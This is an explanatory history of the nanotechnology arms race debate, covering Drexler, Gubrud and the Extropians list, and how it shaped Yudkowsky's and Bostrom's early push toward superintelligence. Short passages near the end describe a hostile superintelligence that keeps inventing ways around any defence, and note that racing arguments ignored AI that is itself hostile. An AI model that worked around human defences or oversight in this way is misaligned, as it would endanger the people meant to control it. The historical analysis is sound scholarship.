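# How the nanotechnology arms race debate prefigured AI race arguments

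## What was the nanotechnology arms race debate?

The nanotechnology arms race debate, which took place mostly between 1986 and the early 2000s, was about what would happen if rival states competed to build machines that could assemble products molecule by molecule. Participants asked who would win, whether competing would make the technology more dangerous, and whether one trusted group should win and then stop everyone else. They were few, most of them worked outside government, and no one has built the machines they argued about. The debate matters to the history of artificial intelligence (AI) because several participants, including the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, went on to found the study of AI risk.

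### Molecular manufacturing

The debate began with *Engines of Creation* (1986), a popular book by the MIT-trained engineer K. Eric Drexler. Drexler divided technology into two styles. Bulk technology, which in his account ranges from chipped flint to silicon chips, handles atoms in large groups. Even a single transistor of the mid-1980s held trillions of them. Molecular technology would put individual molecules where a designer wanted them. He also called this second style "nanotechnology", after the nanometre, a billionth of a metre, which is the scale of molecules.

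Drexler's main evidence that such machines could exist came from living cells. A ribosome, the part of a cell that makes proteins, moves along a strand of RNA and joins amino acids in the order the strand specifies. It is, in effect, a programmable machine made of molecules. Drexler proposed that engineers start by designing new proteins to serve as motors, bearings and tiny robot arms, then use the arms to build tougher machines out of other materials. The eventual goal was the *assembler*, his name for a nanoscale machine that positions molecules and could build many kinds of product. With the right instructions and raw materials, an assembler could also build a copy of itself, which would make it a *replicator*.

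Most of the hope and nearly all of the alarm came from self-replication. A population of replicators grows in proportion to its size, whereas an ordinary factory produces goods at a fixed rate. In his technical sequel, *Nanosystems* (1992), Drexler claimed that a production system could double its capital stock in under 10,000 seconds, or a little less than three hours, according to Open Philanthropy, an American grantmaker that looked briefly into the field in the 2010s. For comparison, Bostrom (2005), in *A History of Transhumanist Thought*, put the doubling time of the modern world economy at about fifteen years.

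Drexler later changed his proposed design for nanotechnology. The Foresight Institute, which he co-founded to promote the subject, describes a move from swarms of microscopic assemblers to a desktop factory, about the size of a microwave oven, that would turn pure industrial chemicals into finished products. This made runaway copying much less of a worry, but it did little to reassure people concerned about weapons, because one desktop factory could still build another.

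In the arms race debate, "nanotechnology" always has Drexler's narrow sense, which has very little in common with what most laboratories now call nanotechnology. *Nanotechnology Critique* (1990) compared three uses of the word. The director of a facility at Cornell used it for making ever smaller devices with chip-making techniques, an MIT chemist used it for synthetic chemistry, and Drexler used it for self-replicating robots. The broader uses became standard. The United States' National Nanotechnology Initiative, which received more than $1.5 billion in the 2015 federal budget, covers work such as carbon nanotubes and folded DNA structures, and Open Philanthropy found no focused programme anywhere aimed at molecular manufacturing.

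Scientists have not settled whether molecular manufacturing is possible. A committee of the US National Academy of Sciences named no specific flaw in Drexler's calculations but did not think anyone could reliably predict the speed or error rates of such systems. Britain's Royal Society saw no evidence for them in the peer-reviewed literature, and the Nobel Prize-winning chemist Richard Smalley held that non-biological assemblers were impossible. People in the arms race debate mostly avoided this dispute by arguing about what the political consequences would be if assemblers were feasible. That is a legitimate way to reason, but its conclusions are less useful the less likely assemblers are to be feasible.

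### Accident, war and oppression

Grey goo, the scenario in which runaway replicators consume the living world by accident, is the best-known danger in this literature but the least relevant to arms races. Drexler warned in 1986 that tough artificial "bacteria" could out-compete real ones and reduce the biosphere to dust within days.

In *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations* (2000), the engineer Robert Freitas calculated how quickly self-replicating machines could use up all the carbon in living things. If a replicator population starts with mass M0 and has a copying time of τ, its mass after time t is at most M0 · e^(t/τ). The descendants of a single machine of about 70 million atoms, with a copying time of 100 seconds, would need about 76 copying times, or a little over two hours. This theoretical limit assumes that the machines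 start out evenly spread over the globe and never overheat. In practice they would give off a great deal of heat. Replicators slow enough to warm the planet by only about 4°C would need some 20 months, and faster ones would run hotter and so be detectable sooner. Freitas also thought it highly unlikely that such machines would arise by accident alone, because somebody would have to deliberately engineer them to survive outdoors and digest almost anything.

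The second fear was that states would deliberately use molecular manufacturing to make weapons quickly, cheaply and in vast numbers, and then fight. Contributors to the Extropians mailing list, an online forum of the 1990s, called this *nanowar*. The fullest treatment from the period is Mark Gubrud's *Nanotechnology and International Security* (1997), which he wrote at the University of Maryland for a Foresight conference. Gubrud gave little weight to exotic weapons. He pointed out that a germ programmed to kill people with certain DNA is no use against an enemy whose war machine does not depend on people. He worried more about how many weapons states could build and how fast. Nuclear weapons had produced a stalemate, but rivals who could double and redouble their arsenals at low cost would each be afraid of starting late. In 1997, he wrote, "there isn't any race and no one is even close."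 He expected a race to begin when assemblers looked to be within reach of, say, a five-year effort.

The third fear was that a government would turn on its own people. In chapter 11 of *Engines*, Drexler observed that states have always needed people as workers, so even brutal governments had a reason to keep most of their subjects alive. Assemblers and AI systems together could remove that reason. Gubrud similarly listed mass deportation and genocide among the things that undemocratic states might inflict on "surplus" populations. Such oppression requires no foreign rival, but it raises the stakes of who wins the race, because victory by a government that no longer needs people might be worse than a war.

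These fears call for different remedies, which is why it does harm to run them together. Sealed laboratories, and factory designs that cannot work outside the factory, are good protection against an accident and no protection against a government that builds weapons on purpose. An arms control treaty may restrain two states from attacking each other while leaving each free to do as it likes at home. (Drexler's own favoured defence against dangerous replicators, an automated system he called an active shield, would in principle work whether their release was an accident or an attack.)

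Over time, the specialists shifted their focus from accidents to war. In *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, Freitas and Merkle (2004) cite a claim by the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, a small research group, that molecular manufacturing carries no risk of producing grey goo by accident, though somebody might one day build it deliberately. They also quote a 2004 paper by Chris Phoenix and Drexler, who wrote that dangerous systems are "best considered in the context of military competition and arms control."

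Public attention did not follow them. The Foresight Institute concedes that the grey goo image put many scientists off Drexler's proposal altogether. When Bill Joy, co-founder of Sun Microsystems, raised the alarm in April 2000, he focused on another danger, the "surprising and terrible empowerment of extreme individuals". He feared terrorists and lone fanatics, who are not part of an arms race. *Nanotechnology And Mass Destruction*, an article on arms control, uses Joy's words as its epigraph.

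### Foresight and the Extropians

Drexler and Christine Peterson founded the Foresight Institute in 1986, the year *Engines* appeared. Local enthusiasts formed study groups, and two of these, one made up of students, organised a conference in Seattle in February 1989, which Cramer (1989) describes in *Report on Nanocon 1*. The first Foresight conference followed that October. According to the Foresight Institute's retrospective *1989*, 150 invited participants met in Palo Alto, where researchers from IBM, Bell Labs and DuPont presented laboratory work. Ralph Merkle spoke on controlling self-replicating systems, and Arthur Kantrowitz argued for keeping research open rather than classified. Joy, who issued his warning eleven years later, also spoke.

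Competition between nations was a theme from the opening session. The Japanese government had made molecular systems engineering a national priority, and a Japanese delegation was in the room when Drexler warned that the United States "must join in or risk being left behind." He meant scientific and industrial rivalry. Two years later, in *Unbounding the Future* (1991), Drexler, Peterson and Gayle Pergamit described how such rivalry might become military. In a scenario in their chapter *Policy and Prospects*, trade disputes spoil cooperation, economic competition leads countries to keep research secret from one another, and military planners, who must worry about what rivals could do rather than what they intend, respond to the secrecy with weapons programmes. Nanotechnology then arrives amid an "accelerating multilateral arms race." This scenario is in some tension with the 1989 warning,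 though the same people were responsible for both.

The other main venue was less formal. Max More and Tom Morrow started *Extropy* magazine in 1988 and founded the Extropy Institute in 1992 to promote the use of technology to overcome human limits, including ageing and death. The debate took place on their e-mail list, which began in 1991 according to *Extropy Institute information* (More, 1997). The list leaned strongly libertarian, so proposals to hand a dangerous technology to a government were poorly received. *Engines* was close to required reading, and *Selected Items from the Extropianism FAQ* names it among ten books that cover the basics, alongside *Mind Children* by the roboticist Hans Moravec.

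Drexler, Bostrom and Yudkowsky were all members of the extropians mailing list. Bostrom later recalled the economist Robin Hanson, the programmer Hal Finney and the neuroscience student Anders Sandberg as among the more thoughtful regulars, but called the general quality of postings varied, "putting it mildly". *An interactive version of the extropians mailing list*, the announcement of a searchable archive, gives the size of the original collection as about 130,000 messages by some 2,000 authors over roughly eight years. That averages about 45 messages a day, but traffic was uneven. Wilson (1994), in *Extropians List Statistics 5/23 (fwd)*, passed on figures for a slow period in which 21 people posted a total of 24 messages.

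The record is also incomplete, because the list once admitted only paying members and nobody kept a public archive of its first years. Yudkowsky (1999) learned of this from another subscriber and, in *Re: Nextropians*, reacted as if a great library had burned. As a result, the surviving messages can show that an argument was circulating by a certain date, but seldom who made it first.

Even with 2,000 names on the list, very few people thought seriously about nanotechnology and war. A Foresight gathering for "leaders and visionaries" in May 1999 was planned for 200 people. As late as 2013, the institute's annual revenue was $814,135, and that of its sister organisation, the Institute for Molecular Manufacturing, was $2,194. Some of the same people were active in both nanotechnology and Extropian circles. Marvin Minsky of MIT, one of the founders of AI research, wrote the foreword to *Engines*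 and gave the keynote address at the Extropians' second conference in 1995. A group like this can develop ideas quickly, but it can also mistake agreement among its members for evidence that they are right. Few of them had professional experience of arms control or military planning.

### AI in the debate from the start

Minsky's foreword already discussed AI and nanotechnology together, comparing nanotechnology's likely effect on material life with that of metals and electricity, and AI's likely effect on thought with that of language and writing. Drexler expected AI systems to automate the engineering work of finding useful arrangements of atoms, without which the power to place atoms would be of little use.

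Drexler gave AI a larger part in chapter 11, "Engines of Destruction", where he treated it alongside assemblers as a source of sudden military breakthroughs. He wrote that AI systems able to build better AI systems would allow an "explosion of capability." This closely resembles replication, since in both cases the product can be used to produce more. The statistician I. J. Good had already described an "intelligence explosion" in 1965, but *Engines* put the idea in a chapter about states and military power.

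Gubrud kept the pairing eleven years later. He wrote of "assembler-based nanotechnology and artificial general intelligence", an early use of the latter term, which AI companies have since made familiar as a name for systems with broadly human abilities. He thought that either self-replicating manufacturing or military production fully automated by advanced AI would make a confrontation between equals unstable. His argument therefore required some way to expand arms production without much labour or cost, but not necessarily assemblers. Someone who lost faith in assemblers could substitute AI and keep the rest of the reasoning. Still, nanotechnology was the main subject, and AI was usually treated as something that would speed it up. The balance was shifting by May 2000, when the Foresight Institute launched a news blog, Nanodot, with a first post about a paper on "seed AI", Yudkowsky's term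 for an AI built to improve its own design repeatedly until it exceeds human intelligence.

AI race arguments today start from the claim that states or companies are competing to build the most capable AI systems, and that whoever succeeds first may gain a large and perhaps lasting advantage. Some people conclude that their own side must hurry, while others think the hurry itself is the danger because competitors under pressure will neglect precautions.

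### The main texts, 1986 to 2014

- **1986:** Drexler, *Engines of Creation*. Assemblers, replicators and grey goo, with AI as a second source of military breakthroughs.
- **1991:** Drexler, Peterson and Pergamit, *Unbounding the Future*. Includes the scenario in which trade rivalry becomes an arms race.
- **1992:** Drexler, *Nanosystems*. The technical case for molecular manufacturing.
- **1997:** Gubrud, *Nanotechnology and International Security*. The most developed arms race argument of the period.
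- **April 2000:** Joy, *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*. A call to give up the most dangerous lines of research.
- **April 2000:** Freitas, *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy*. Puts numbers on grey goo.
- **2000:** Yudkowsky, *Coding a Transhuman AI 2.0a*. A design for seed AI.
- **2002:** Bostrom, *Existential Risks*. Treats nanotechnology and AI together among threats to humanity's survival.
- **2004:** Phoenix and Drexler, *Safe Exponential Manufacturing*. Moves the emphasis from accidents to military competition.
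- **2005:** Altmann, *Nanotechnology and Preventive Arms Control*. Surveys military research on nanotechnology in the broad sense, and possible limits on it.
- **2013:** Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, *Racing to the Precipice*. A mathematical model of an AI race.
- **2014:** Bostrom, *Superintelligence*. The book that brought the argument about a decisive lead in AI to a wide readership.

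## Why was the first state with assemblers expected to win?

Drexler expected the first state with assemblers to win because it could produce new weapons faster than any rival could respond. In *Engines of Creation*, he wrote that a state with the breakthrough could "rapidly create a decisive military force". He reasoned that replicators would multiply very fast and could make almost anything, and that engineers would have designed the weapons before the first assembler existed. The claim about design is as important to the argument as the more striking claim about replication, and critics found it easier to attack.

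### From breakthrough to arsenal

Drexler estimated how fast a replicator could copy itself from the number of atoms it contains and the speed at which a molecular arm could place them. He thought a flexible replicator with several arms, a reader for its instruction tape and a simple computer would contain fewer than 150 million atoms, but he assumed a billion to leave a wide margin. He also assumed that the arm could place a million atoms a second. Fast enzymes already process almost a million molecules a second. Small limbs also move faster than large ones, and an assembler arm would be about fifty million times shorter than a human arm, so a million movements a second would be slow for it. At that speed, placing a billion atoms takes 1,000 seconds (nearly 17 minutes), about as long as a bacterium takes to copy itself under good conditions.

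A replicator working alone for ten hours would build 36 copies. If every copy also builds copies, the population doubles 36 times in the same ten hours, reaching about 68.7 billion.

If the atoms weigh about as much as carbon atoms, 68 billion of these machines weigh only about a milligram. Another 30 doublings, taking a little over eight hours, bring the total to roughly a ton, which agrees with Drexler's figure of a ton in less than a day. He also calculated that the machines would outweigh the Earth in less than two days, but pointed out that the bottle of chemicals would be empty long before then.

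The second claim, that replicators could make almost anything, follows from how an assembler works. A machine that can copy itself in 1,000 seconds can, with different instructions, build something else of its own size in the same time, so a ton of replicators can build a ton of other products about as quickly. Heat limits how fast assemblers can build. Drexler calculated that a sheet of them laying down a metre of solid material a day would give off enough heat per square metre to cook hundreds of steaks at once. To get around this, he proposed making small blocks in many places and stacking them, or building throughout a scaffold with coolant running through it. His example was a rocket engine that grows in a vat in less than a day with almost no human attention and has over 90 percent less mass than a metal one. A state that could make rocket engines this way could presumably make missiles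 too.

The third claim, design-ahead, is that engineers could design products for assemblers before anyone had built one. A new production method usually takes years to yield new products, because engineers must first learn what to make with it. Drexler thought assemblers would be different because engineers would know well in advance what assemblers could do and would have software for simulating molecules. They could design whole systems on the computer, allow generous margins for error and prepare alternatives in case some designs failed. Competitive pressure would lead companies and countries to start this work early. Once assemblers existed, years of design work could "erupt into hardware with unprecedented suddenness."

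Drexler expected automated design to make this leap larger, and he gave a military example. Douglas Lenat of Stanford had written a program called EURISKO, which designed fleets for a naval war game by running simulated battles all night. Lenat culled the designs each morning, and credited himself with about 60 percent of the result. Nobody connected with the program had ever played the game, but their fleet, developed only in simulation, beat those of experienced players to win the national tournament in 1981. A very different fleet won in 1982 after the organisers changed the rules. However, the game's two hundred pages of rules determined everything that could happen in it, whereas engineers who design real weapons in advance may face conditions their simulations left out.

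Together, the three claims imply that the leading state would have its designs ready when the first assembler worked, and tons of production machinery soon afterwards. The futurist Michael Anissimov quotes a passage from *Nano* in which the science writer Ed Regis described Drexler's view that the first nation to develop nanotechnology would become the world's dominant power, "the Leading Force", with weapons against which no other country had a defence. Bostrom later called this kind of lead a decisive strategic advantage.

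### What a lead is worth

The value of a head start depends on how long it is relative to the time the replicating machinery takes to double. Suppose two states start with equal stocks of machinery and grow them at the same rate, but one starts earlier by a time L. If the doubling time is T, the leader has 2^(L/T) times as much machinery as the follower while both are growing. If T is one week, a three-month lead gives the leader about 8,000 times as much, because three months contain about 13 weeks and 2^13 is 8,192. If T is one year, the same lead gives it only about 1.2 times as much.

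| Doubling time | One-week lead | Three-month lead | Three-year lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 seconds | resource limit | resource limit | resource limit |
| One day | 128 | resource limit | resource limit |
| One week | 2 | about 8,000 | resource limit |
| One year | 1.01 | 1.2 | 8 |
| Fifteen years | 1.00 | 1.01 | 1.15 |

"Resource limit" means that the leader would run out of materials or energy before the follower had even begun. The bottom row uses Bostrom's figure for the modern world economy, and it explains why a few months' head start in ordinary industry seldom settles anything. The one-day row corresponds roughly to a later and more modest picture of the technology. Treder (2005), in *War, Interdependence, and Nanotechnology*, described portable factories that produce their own weight in goods every day. If the goods were more factories, the stock would double about once a day.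 (Mike Treder was a co-founder of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology.)

The formula stops applying at the resource limit. A leader that has used up its accessible materials and energy can grow further only by seizing more, while the follower starts late and climbs to its own limit. Very fast replication therefore gives the leader overwhelming superiority for about as long as its original lead. After that, the balance depends on how much territory and energy each side controls. A state that is three months ahead has about three months to act against its rival before the lead expires.

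The formula also measures only production capacity. It leaves out the time needed to design weapons and make them work, which might be longer than the lead. It places no limit on growth from feedstock or energy until they run out. In the formula, the follower starts with nothing, although it might own thousands of nuclear warheads. The formula also assumes that the follower has to make its own breakthrough, but a spy who stole one working replicator and its instructions would end the lead that day.

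### The design bottleneck

A short exchange on the Extropians list in 1998 was about the first of these omissions. Yudkowsky had explained that he wanted to hurry AI along chiefly "to beat the nanotechnologists", since he expected grey goo within a few years. Billy Brown gave the programmer's answer, that somebody still has to design the thing. Even a fairly specialised assembler, he wrote, would have more components than a space shuttle. More ambitious products would have more distinct parts than all of present civilisation, and would take correspondingly more effort to design. Until someone removed this bottleneck, progress would come in "baby steps", and no one group would get far ahead of the rest.

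Drexler's figures give Brown some support. Drexler allowed about a hundred atoms for each moving part, so a replicator of 150 million atoms could have as many as 1.5 million parts. Many of them would be identical, which makes the design task smaller than the count suggests. But all the parts would have to work together, and nobody had built any of them.

Design-ahead solves only part of this problem. The design work was supposed to be finished before the race began, but designing in simulation does not require an assembler, so the follower can also have plans waiting when its own assemblers arrive. Advance design shortens the delay between breakthrough and weapons for everyone. It helps the leader stay ahead only if its designs are better or it has kept them secret.

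Designs that no one has ever built may also fail to work. In *Total Nano Domination* (2008), Yudkowsky praised the conservative assumptions in Drexler's *Nanosystems* except on debugging, where Drexler had assumed that a failed component fails visibly, immediately and without side effects. Yudkowsky compared this with software, where programmers control every bit in a computer but it still takes millions of programmers to make the bits do what people want. If molecular machines are anything like programs, their designs would need testing that could begin only once assemblers existed.

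By then Yudkowsky had moved closer to Brown's position. He began with a fast case, in which a hundred groups are working on self-replicating machines and one succeeds a week before the others. If only replication speed mattered, that week would be enough to take over the world. But he observed that the leading group would also need a way to control people, such as fusion weapons or microscopic surveillance devices, and that each of these is a large engineering project. Unless someone had already published finished designs, a week might be far too short.

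He also doubted that one country would suddenly have self-replication while its rivals had none. A factory might make 25 percent of its own parts, then 50, then 90, then 99, while still needing "one last expensive computer chip". By the time one country had machines that could copy themselves using only resources from the environment, others would have machines that copied themselves from prepared feedstock, and still others would be building some on assembly lines.

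This objection is good, but it proves less than it seems to. Suppose a factory makes a share f of its own value and ordinary industry supplies the rest at a steady rate. The same outside effort then yields 1/(1−f) times as many factories, which is twice as many at 50 percent, ten times at 90 percent and a hundred times at 99 percent. But the number of factories still grows linearly, because it is limited by what outside industry supplies. It doubles repeatedly only when f reaches 100 percent. Most of the military significance therefore lies in reaching 100 percent, even if technical progress up to that point has been smooth.

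Yudkowsky was willing to believe in a gradual ascent in which no state gets a sudden advantage, mainly because design would be difficult, but the prospect still worried him. A modern computer sent back to 1950 would not let its owner conquer the world, because the owner would have no chip factories to make more. A nanofactory needs no outside supply chain, so a state could add each laboratory improvement to its weapons almost at once. He imagined a defence minister learning of a better battery and having five minutes before a rival's weapons incorporate it.

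### Why Gubrud expected several powers at once

Gubrud had made the fullest case against expecting a decisive lead eleven years earlier, while conceding most of Drexler's premises. In *Nanotechnology and International Security* he agreed that a large enough lead would be decisive. In his account, the leader could dig deep shelters for its whole population in perhaps a matter of days, build missile interceptors in almost any number, and slip sabotage devices as small as tiny insects into a rival's territory to disable its weapons. He thought such a power could probably disarm even the United States of 1997 with impunity. But he disputed the assumption that one side would advance while the other did not, and he blamed the same assumption for the Pentagon's confident plans of the 1990s.

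His first reason was cost. He suggested that the price of developing assemblers is probably "a steep function of its earliness". A country that wants them early has to pay for tools and knowledge that general progress in chemistry and computing would supply more cheaply later. The United States might spend a very large sum and gain a few years. Because the price keeps falling, even a state that could not afford a Manhattan Project might develop assemblers soon after the leaders.

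Gubrud also did not expect any government to spend that much without a threat as compelling as the one that prompted the American atomic bomb project. He expected sceptics to control the budget and the research to have to fund itself through commercial products. An industry that grows this way tends to develop in several countries at once. He named the United States, Japan and Europe as the likely front-runners, with others joining in, including Russia, China, India and Israel. Drexler had by then written something similar in *Policy and Prospects*, whose 1991 scenario has Japan first, Europe second and the United States third.

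The cost argument against a lead is plausible, but Gubrud offered no figures for how steep the curve is. The argument also depends on governments remaining unpersuaded, because one that believed Drexler would have reason to pay the high early price. Gubrud allowed that a very large budget might be warranted if people understood what molecular manufacturing could do.

Gubrud's second reason was nuclear weapons, which he expected to remain a powerful deterrent until nanoscale systems were very refined. A defence against them must be almost perfect, because one missile that gets through does unacceptable damage. Small machines are also likely to be especially sensitive to radiation. And a state that saw itself falling behind could gain time with more warheads, better hiding places and new delivery systems. He noted that states had manufactured about 125,000 nuclear explosives since 1945, and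 that a country with America's resources could build hundreds of thousands more with conventional technology.

He added that politicians in a democracy would probably lack the nerve to attack a large power that had not provoked them. That is a reasonable guess, but it offers little reassurance if the leading state is not a democracy.

For this argument to succeed, deterrence has to hold only until the rival has its own assemblers, because the leader would then lose its superiority. Gubrud estimated that the lead would last "at most a few years", during which the leader would have to decide whether to impose a world order that prevented any competitor from arising.

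Tom McCarthy's *Molecular Nanotechnology and the World System*, a paper that was online by March 2000, approached the question through international relations. According to Geoff Holland of the Institute for Global Futures Research, who replied to it on an academic mailing list, McCarthy suggested that technology could become the defining resource of the twenty-first century. If so, a lead in research would turn fairly directly into a lead in power, because a lack of territory, population or existing factories would no longer hold the leader back. Gubrud similarly wrote that a nation's military potential would depend first on its place in the technology race and only second on natural resources, since most countries have enough to support an arsenal far larger than any in history.

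Holland disliked McCarthy's habit of writing that nanotechnology *will* do things. He recalled that people in 1950 expected every home to have a robot by 1970, and noted that forty years of fusion research had not produced a power plant. More usefully, he argued that technology may become the key resource only to the extent that someone can monopolise it, rather than public institutions developing it and sharing the results. The first-mover case depends on the same condition, because most of what the leader has is information, and its lead can last only as long as it keeps that information from leaking.

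### The danger between near-equals

Brown more or less thought that the danger would pass if no state got a decisive lead. He trusted no single being with unlimited power, and hoped that a large community of near-equals would "place constraints on one another". Gubrud made nearly the same forecast but was alarmed by it.

Gubrud argued that molecular manufacturing would worsen two kinds of instability identified in Cold War strategy. An arms race is unstable if surging ahead brings a significant advantage, because each side then has reason to build faster than it expects the other to. A crisis is unstable if moving first brings a significant advantage in the fighting that follows.

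Gubrud supposed that mature replicators might copy themselves in as little as fifteen minutes. In an arms race, a nation that started its build-up fifteen minutes late would then face a force about twice the size of its own, and one that started an hour late would face a force sixteen times the size. Gubrud thought that even a few-to-one imbalance might be enough to assure the success of a surprise attack. During the Cold War a government could take months to decide whether to match a Soviet programme, but in this race even the length of a meeting would be too long a delay. The build-up would slow only when each side began to run short of matter and energy, possibly within hours, and by then both would have unprecedented masses of weapons.

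Gubrud's crisis argument starts from nuclear deterrence, which rested partly on submarines that could hide in the oceans and survive a first strike. He expected vast numbers of tiny sensors to make hiding impossible. He also expected both sides to fill the oceans and the space around the Earth with small fighting machines, mixed together. As their numbers grew, the average distance between opposing machines would shrink, and so would the time needed for an attack. An aggressor that struck everywhere at once could do its damage before the victim's machines had passed on a warning, since no signal travels faster than light. Each commander would therefore have a reason to strike first, and would know that the other had the same reason.

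Exact equality is also unlikely, and Gubrud thought small differences would make matters worse. The slightly weaker side might begin building early and in secret, then feel it had to use its temporary advantage before losing it. An established power that saw a newcomer gaining quickly might attack to stop it.

Others later reasoned similarly. A January 1999 message to the Extropians list argued that nanotechnology would have a better first-strike capability than nuclear weapons and a less visible lead time, so mutual assured destruction, in which neither side attacks because each could destroy the other in return, would not work. Treder extended the argument to trade. He held that mutual assured destruction and economic dependence on one another had kept the great powers from a third world war. Countries that could make everything at home would have less incentive to stay on good terms, and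 since a factory could produce vast numbers of weapons overnight, nobody would know how strong a neighbour was. He allowed that this uncertainty might make governments cautious, but thought it might equally tempt them to strike first.

*Nano-Guns, Nano-Germs, and Nano-Steel*, a later essay that cites Treder, still includes the older claim about a sole winner alongside the newer one. If all sides have molecular manufacturing, the war could last a relatively long time and kill billions, but if only one has it, the war might end very quickly and leave the victor "in total command of the world".

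### The premises on each side

Drexler and Gubrud both assumed fast replication, but their arguments depend on it at different stages. In Drexler's account, the leading state wins because its first replicators are already fast and its rivals have none. In Gubrud's, rival states fear each other because each has fast replicators and losing even an hour would be dangerous. His forecast that they would arrive "more or less" simultaneously is hard to reconcile with a fifteen-minute copying time, since a rival that came a week late would be more than 600 generations behind. His standoff can arise only if the early machines are slow. Gubrud did say that they probably would be, and that they would need special facilities and specialised feedstocks. Nuclear weapons must then protect the states that are behind while they catch up, and only after that can the replicators become as fast as his arms race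 requires.

Drexler's conclusion depends on more conditions than Gubrud's. The leader's untested designs must work, it must keep its secrets, its rival's nuclear weapons must stop deterring it while it still leads, and its government must be willing to attack. Brown's bottleneck directly threatens the first condition but weakens Gubrud's argument much less. A state that cannot invent new weapons quickly can still mass-produce the ones it knows how to make, and a few extra generations of ordinary missiles would be enough to upset a military balance.

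Gubrud's prediction of an arms race also required less agreement about the facts. He thought it implausible that any nation would ever gain a large unilateral advantage, but he called the fear of one "the most compelling reason to expect a nanotechnic arms race". A defence ministry that gave Drexler's argument a ten percent chance of being right might well start building because of that chance alone.

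## Why did the founders of AI risk turn from nanotechnology to AI?

Eliezer Yudkowsky at first tried to build a superhuman AI as fast as he could because he expected nanotechnology to destroy the world if the AI came too late. A few years later he decided that the AI he had been trying to build would itself have caused a catastrophe. Nick Bostrom also wanted superintelligence to arrive before nanotechnology, but he urged more caution from the start and had less to retract later.

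Strictly speaking, neither man came to AI from nanotechnology. Yudkowsky was 17 when he wrote *Nanotechnology* (1996), a letter to someone who had praised the subject in *Fortune*, and in it he already described intelligence enhancement as "far more powerful". He wanted the Singularity, by which he meant the creation of greater-than-human intelligence, for its own sake, and nanotechnology gave him a deadline for reaching it.

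### Beating the nanotechnologists

Yudkowsky's case for AI did not at first include a deadline. In September 1998 he wrote that some generation would eventually have to choose between the Singularity and extinction, and asked why anyone should put it off. If the choice is the same whenever it comes, there is no reason to delay it and little reason to hurry.

By the end of that year, Yudkowsky had a reason for wanting to beat the nanotechnologists. He told the Extropians list that he could not even try to slow them down. According to the message that Brown was answering, a slowdown would only put the technology "in Saddam Hussein's hands instead of Zyvex's". Zyvex was a Texas company that hoped to build an assembler. Yudkowsky also wrote that he would trust an AI over any human being, himself included.

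In January 1999 Yudkowsky, then 19, called Gubrud's paper the only halfway sane analysis he had seen. He dismissed active shields as "a pipe dream" against replicators designed for war, and said humanity's main hope was "a quick kill via AI". He said he would not ask for more time because Zyvex, a nanotechnology company, would not wait.

In March 1999, Yudkowsky gave humanity at most a 30 percent chance of surviving, and probably less. His most realistic estimate put nanowar before 2015 and a successful seed AI in 2020. His most optimistic date for his own AI project was 2006, but he thought nanowar might come as early as 2003. Nanowar came before AI in both cases, and the purpose of his programme was to reverse that order.

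By 1999, Yudkowsky was far more worried about deliberate nanotechnological weapons than about runaway grey goo. In *Navigating nano, AI, and uploading*, Yudkowsky (1999) estimated that after the first assembler, military replicators would take about three months, spacecraft six months, active shields against accidental grey goo a year, and a working lunar colony two years. He did not expect there ever to be a shield against military replicators. Weapons would exist for nine months before any defence, and even longer before people could escape to the Moon. He guessed that the United States government would confiscate Zyvex's work and then either conquer the world or try to keep the secret until somebody launched a pre-emptive nuclear strike.

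Yudkowsky granted that AI and nanotechnology were equally destructive as weapons, but argued that AI could be safer because "an AI can have a conscience." His opponent, a subscriber called den Otter, wanted to delay the Singularity until he could upgrade his own mind. Den Otter thought a superintelligence was a far more formidable weapon than grey goo, because it could keep inventing ways around any defence, whereas goo is stupid and people might avoid it. Yudkowsky replied that this difference mattered little if either one could destroy the planet.

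That reply works only if nanowar would kill everybody. If some people survived in space, as den Otter hoped, a hostile superintelligence would be the worse danger, and one would need more confidence in a superintelligence's conscience before choosing that risk over nanowar.

Yudkowsky himself wondered whether he was being as naive about the abuse of AI as he accused Zyvex of being about military nanotechnology, and whether any technology able to save the world could blow it up two years earlier. He guessed that a self-improving AI would jump from below human intelligence to far above it, so that, with luck, no intermediate version would last long enough for anyone to use it as a weapon. This argument addresses misuse by people, but not the danger of an AI that is itself hostile.

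### *The Plan to Singularity*

At the start of 2000, *The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 2000) turned these arguments into a programme. It proposed an open-source AI project, a new programming language, an AI industry to share the labour, and a nonprofit "Singularity Institute" to coordinate the work. It argued that humanity would win by creating an AI, and added, "To avoid losing, we need to outrace nanotechnology."

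He chose his target date using what he called CRNS time, for "Current Rate No Singularity". He estimated when each technology would arrive if work continued at its present pace and no other technology on his list arrived first and sped it up.

| Technology | Date at the current rate |
|---|---|
| Nanotechnology | 2010 |
| AI | 2020 |
| Devices that enhance the mind by linking it to a computer | 2020 |
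| First contributions from people with brains modified in childhood | 2030 |
| Uploading (copying a human mind into a computer) | 2040 |

Yudkowsky's estimate of when nanotechnology would arrive began with Drexler's prediction of 2015, which *Wired* had quoted in 1995. He combined this with other expert guesses to estimate a 50 percent chance of arrival by 2012 and a 95 percent chance of arrival between 2002 and 2020. He then moved the midpoint to 2010 or earlier after reports of technical breakthroughs and large investments.

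He then asked which of the later technologies could overtake nanotechnology. Uploading was thirty years behind and hard to accelerate, so he ruled it out. AI was only ten years behind, and he thought money and programmers could speed it up comparatively easily. He therefore set a target of 2005 to 2010.

The ranking is a reasonable way to organise guesses, but it is based only on guesses. Yudkowsky also assumed that he could not change the nanotechnology date but could bring the AI date forward by ten years or more, with about $100,000 to get started and $300,000 to be sure of surviving three years. He expected an industry to do most of the work later. If Brown was right about the design bottleneck, the deadline was much less firm than the 2010 date suggests.

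In the appendix, Yudkowsky named the arguments that had convinced him of the danger: Gubrud's paper, McCarthy's paper on nanotechnology and world politics, and the Extropians' own discussion of nanowar. This is direct evidence that the nanotechnology arms race literature shaped the first organised attempt to build a superintelligence for humanity's benefit. He also admitted that he found the descent into chaos hard to picture, though he was much surer of how it would end. He could not find an account of the stages nanotechnology would go through, what it could do at each, or how long the software would take to write.

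In the table of contents Yudkowsky posted with his announcement, *SITE: The Plan to Singularity*, the longest section is "If nanotech comes first". It includes self-sufficient survival stations in space, which would preserve the species even if most people died, and records of AI research that might outlast a nuclear war. It also adapts Drexler's design-ahead to AI. Programmers would write a crude seed AI that no existing computer could run, then wait for nanotechnology to supply computers powerful enough to make up for its stupidity by brute-force search. Yudkowsky considered this the most effective preparation for losing the race to nanotechnology.

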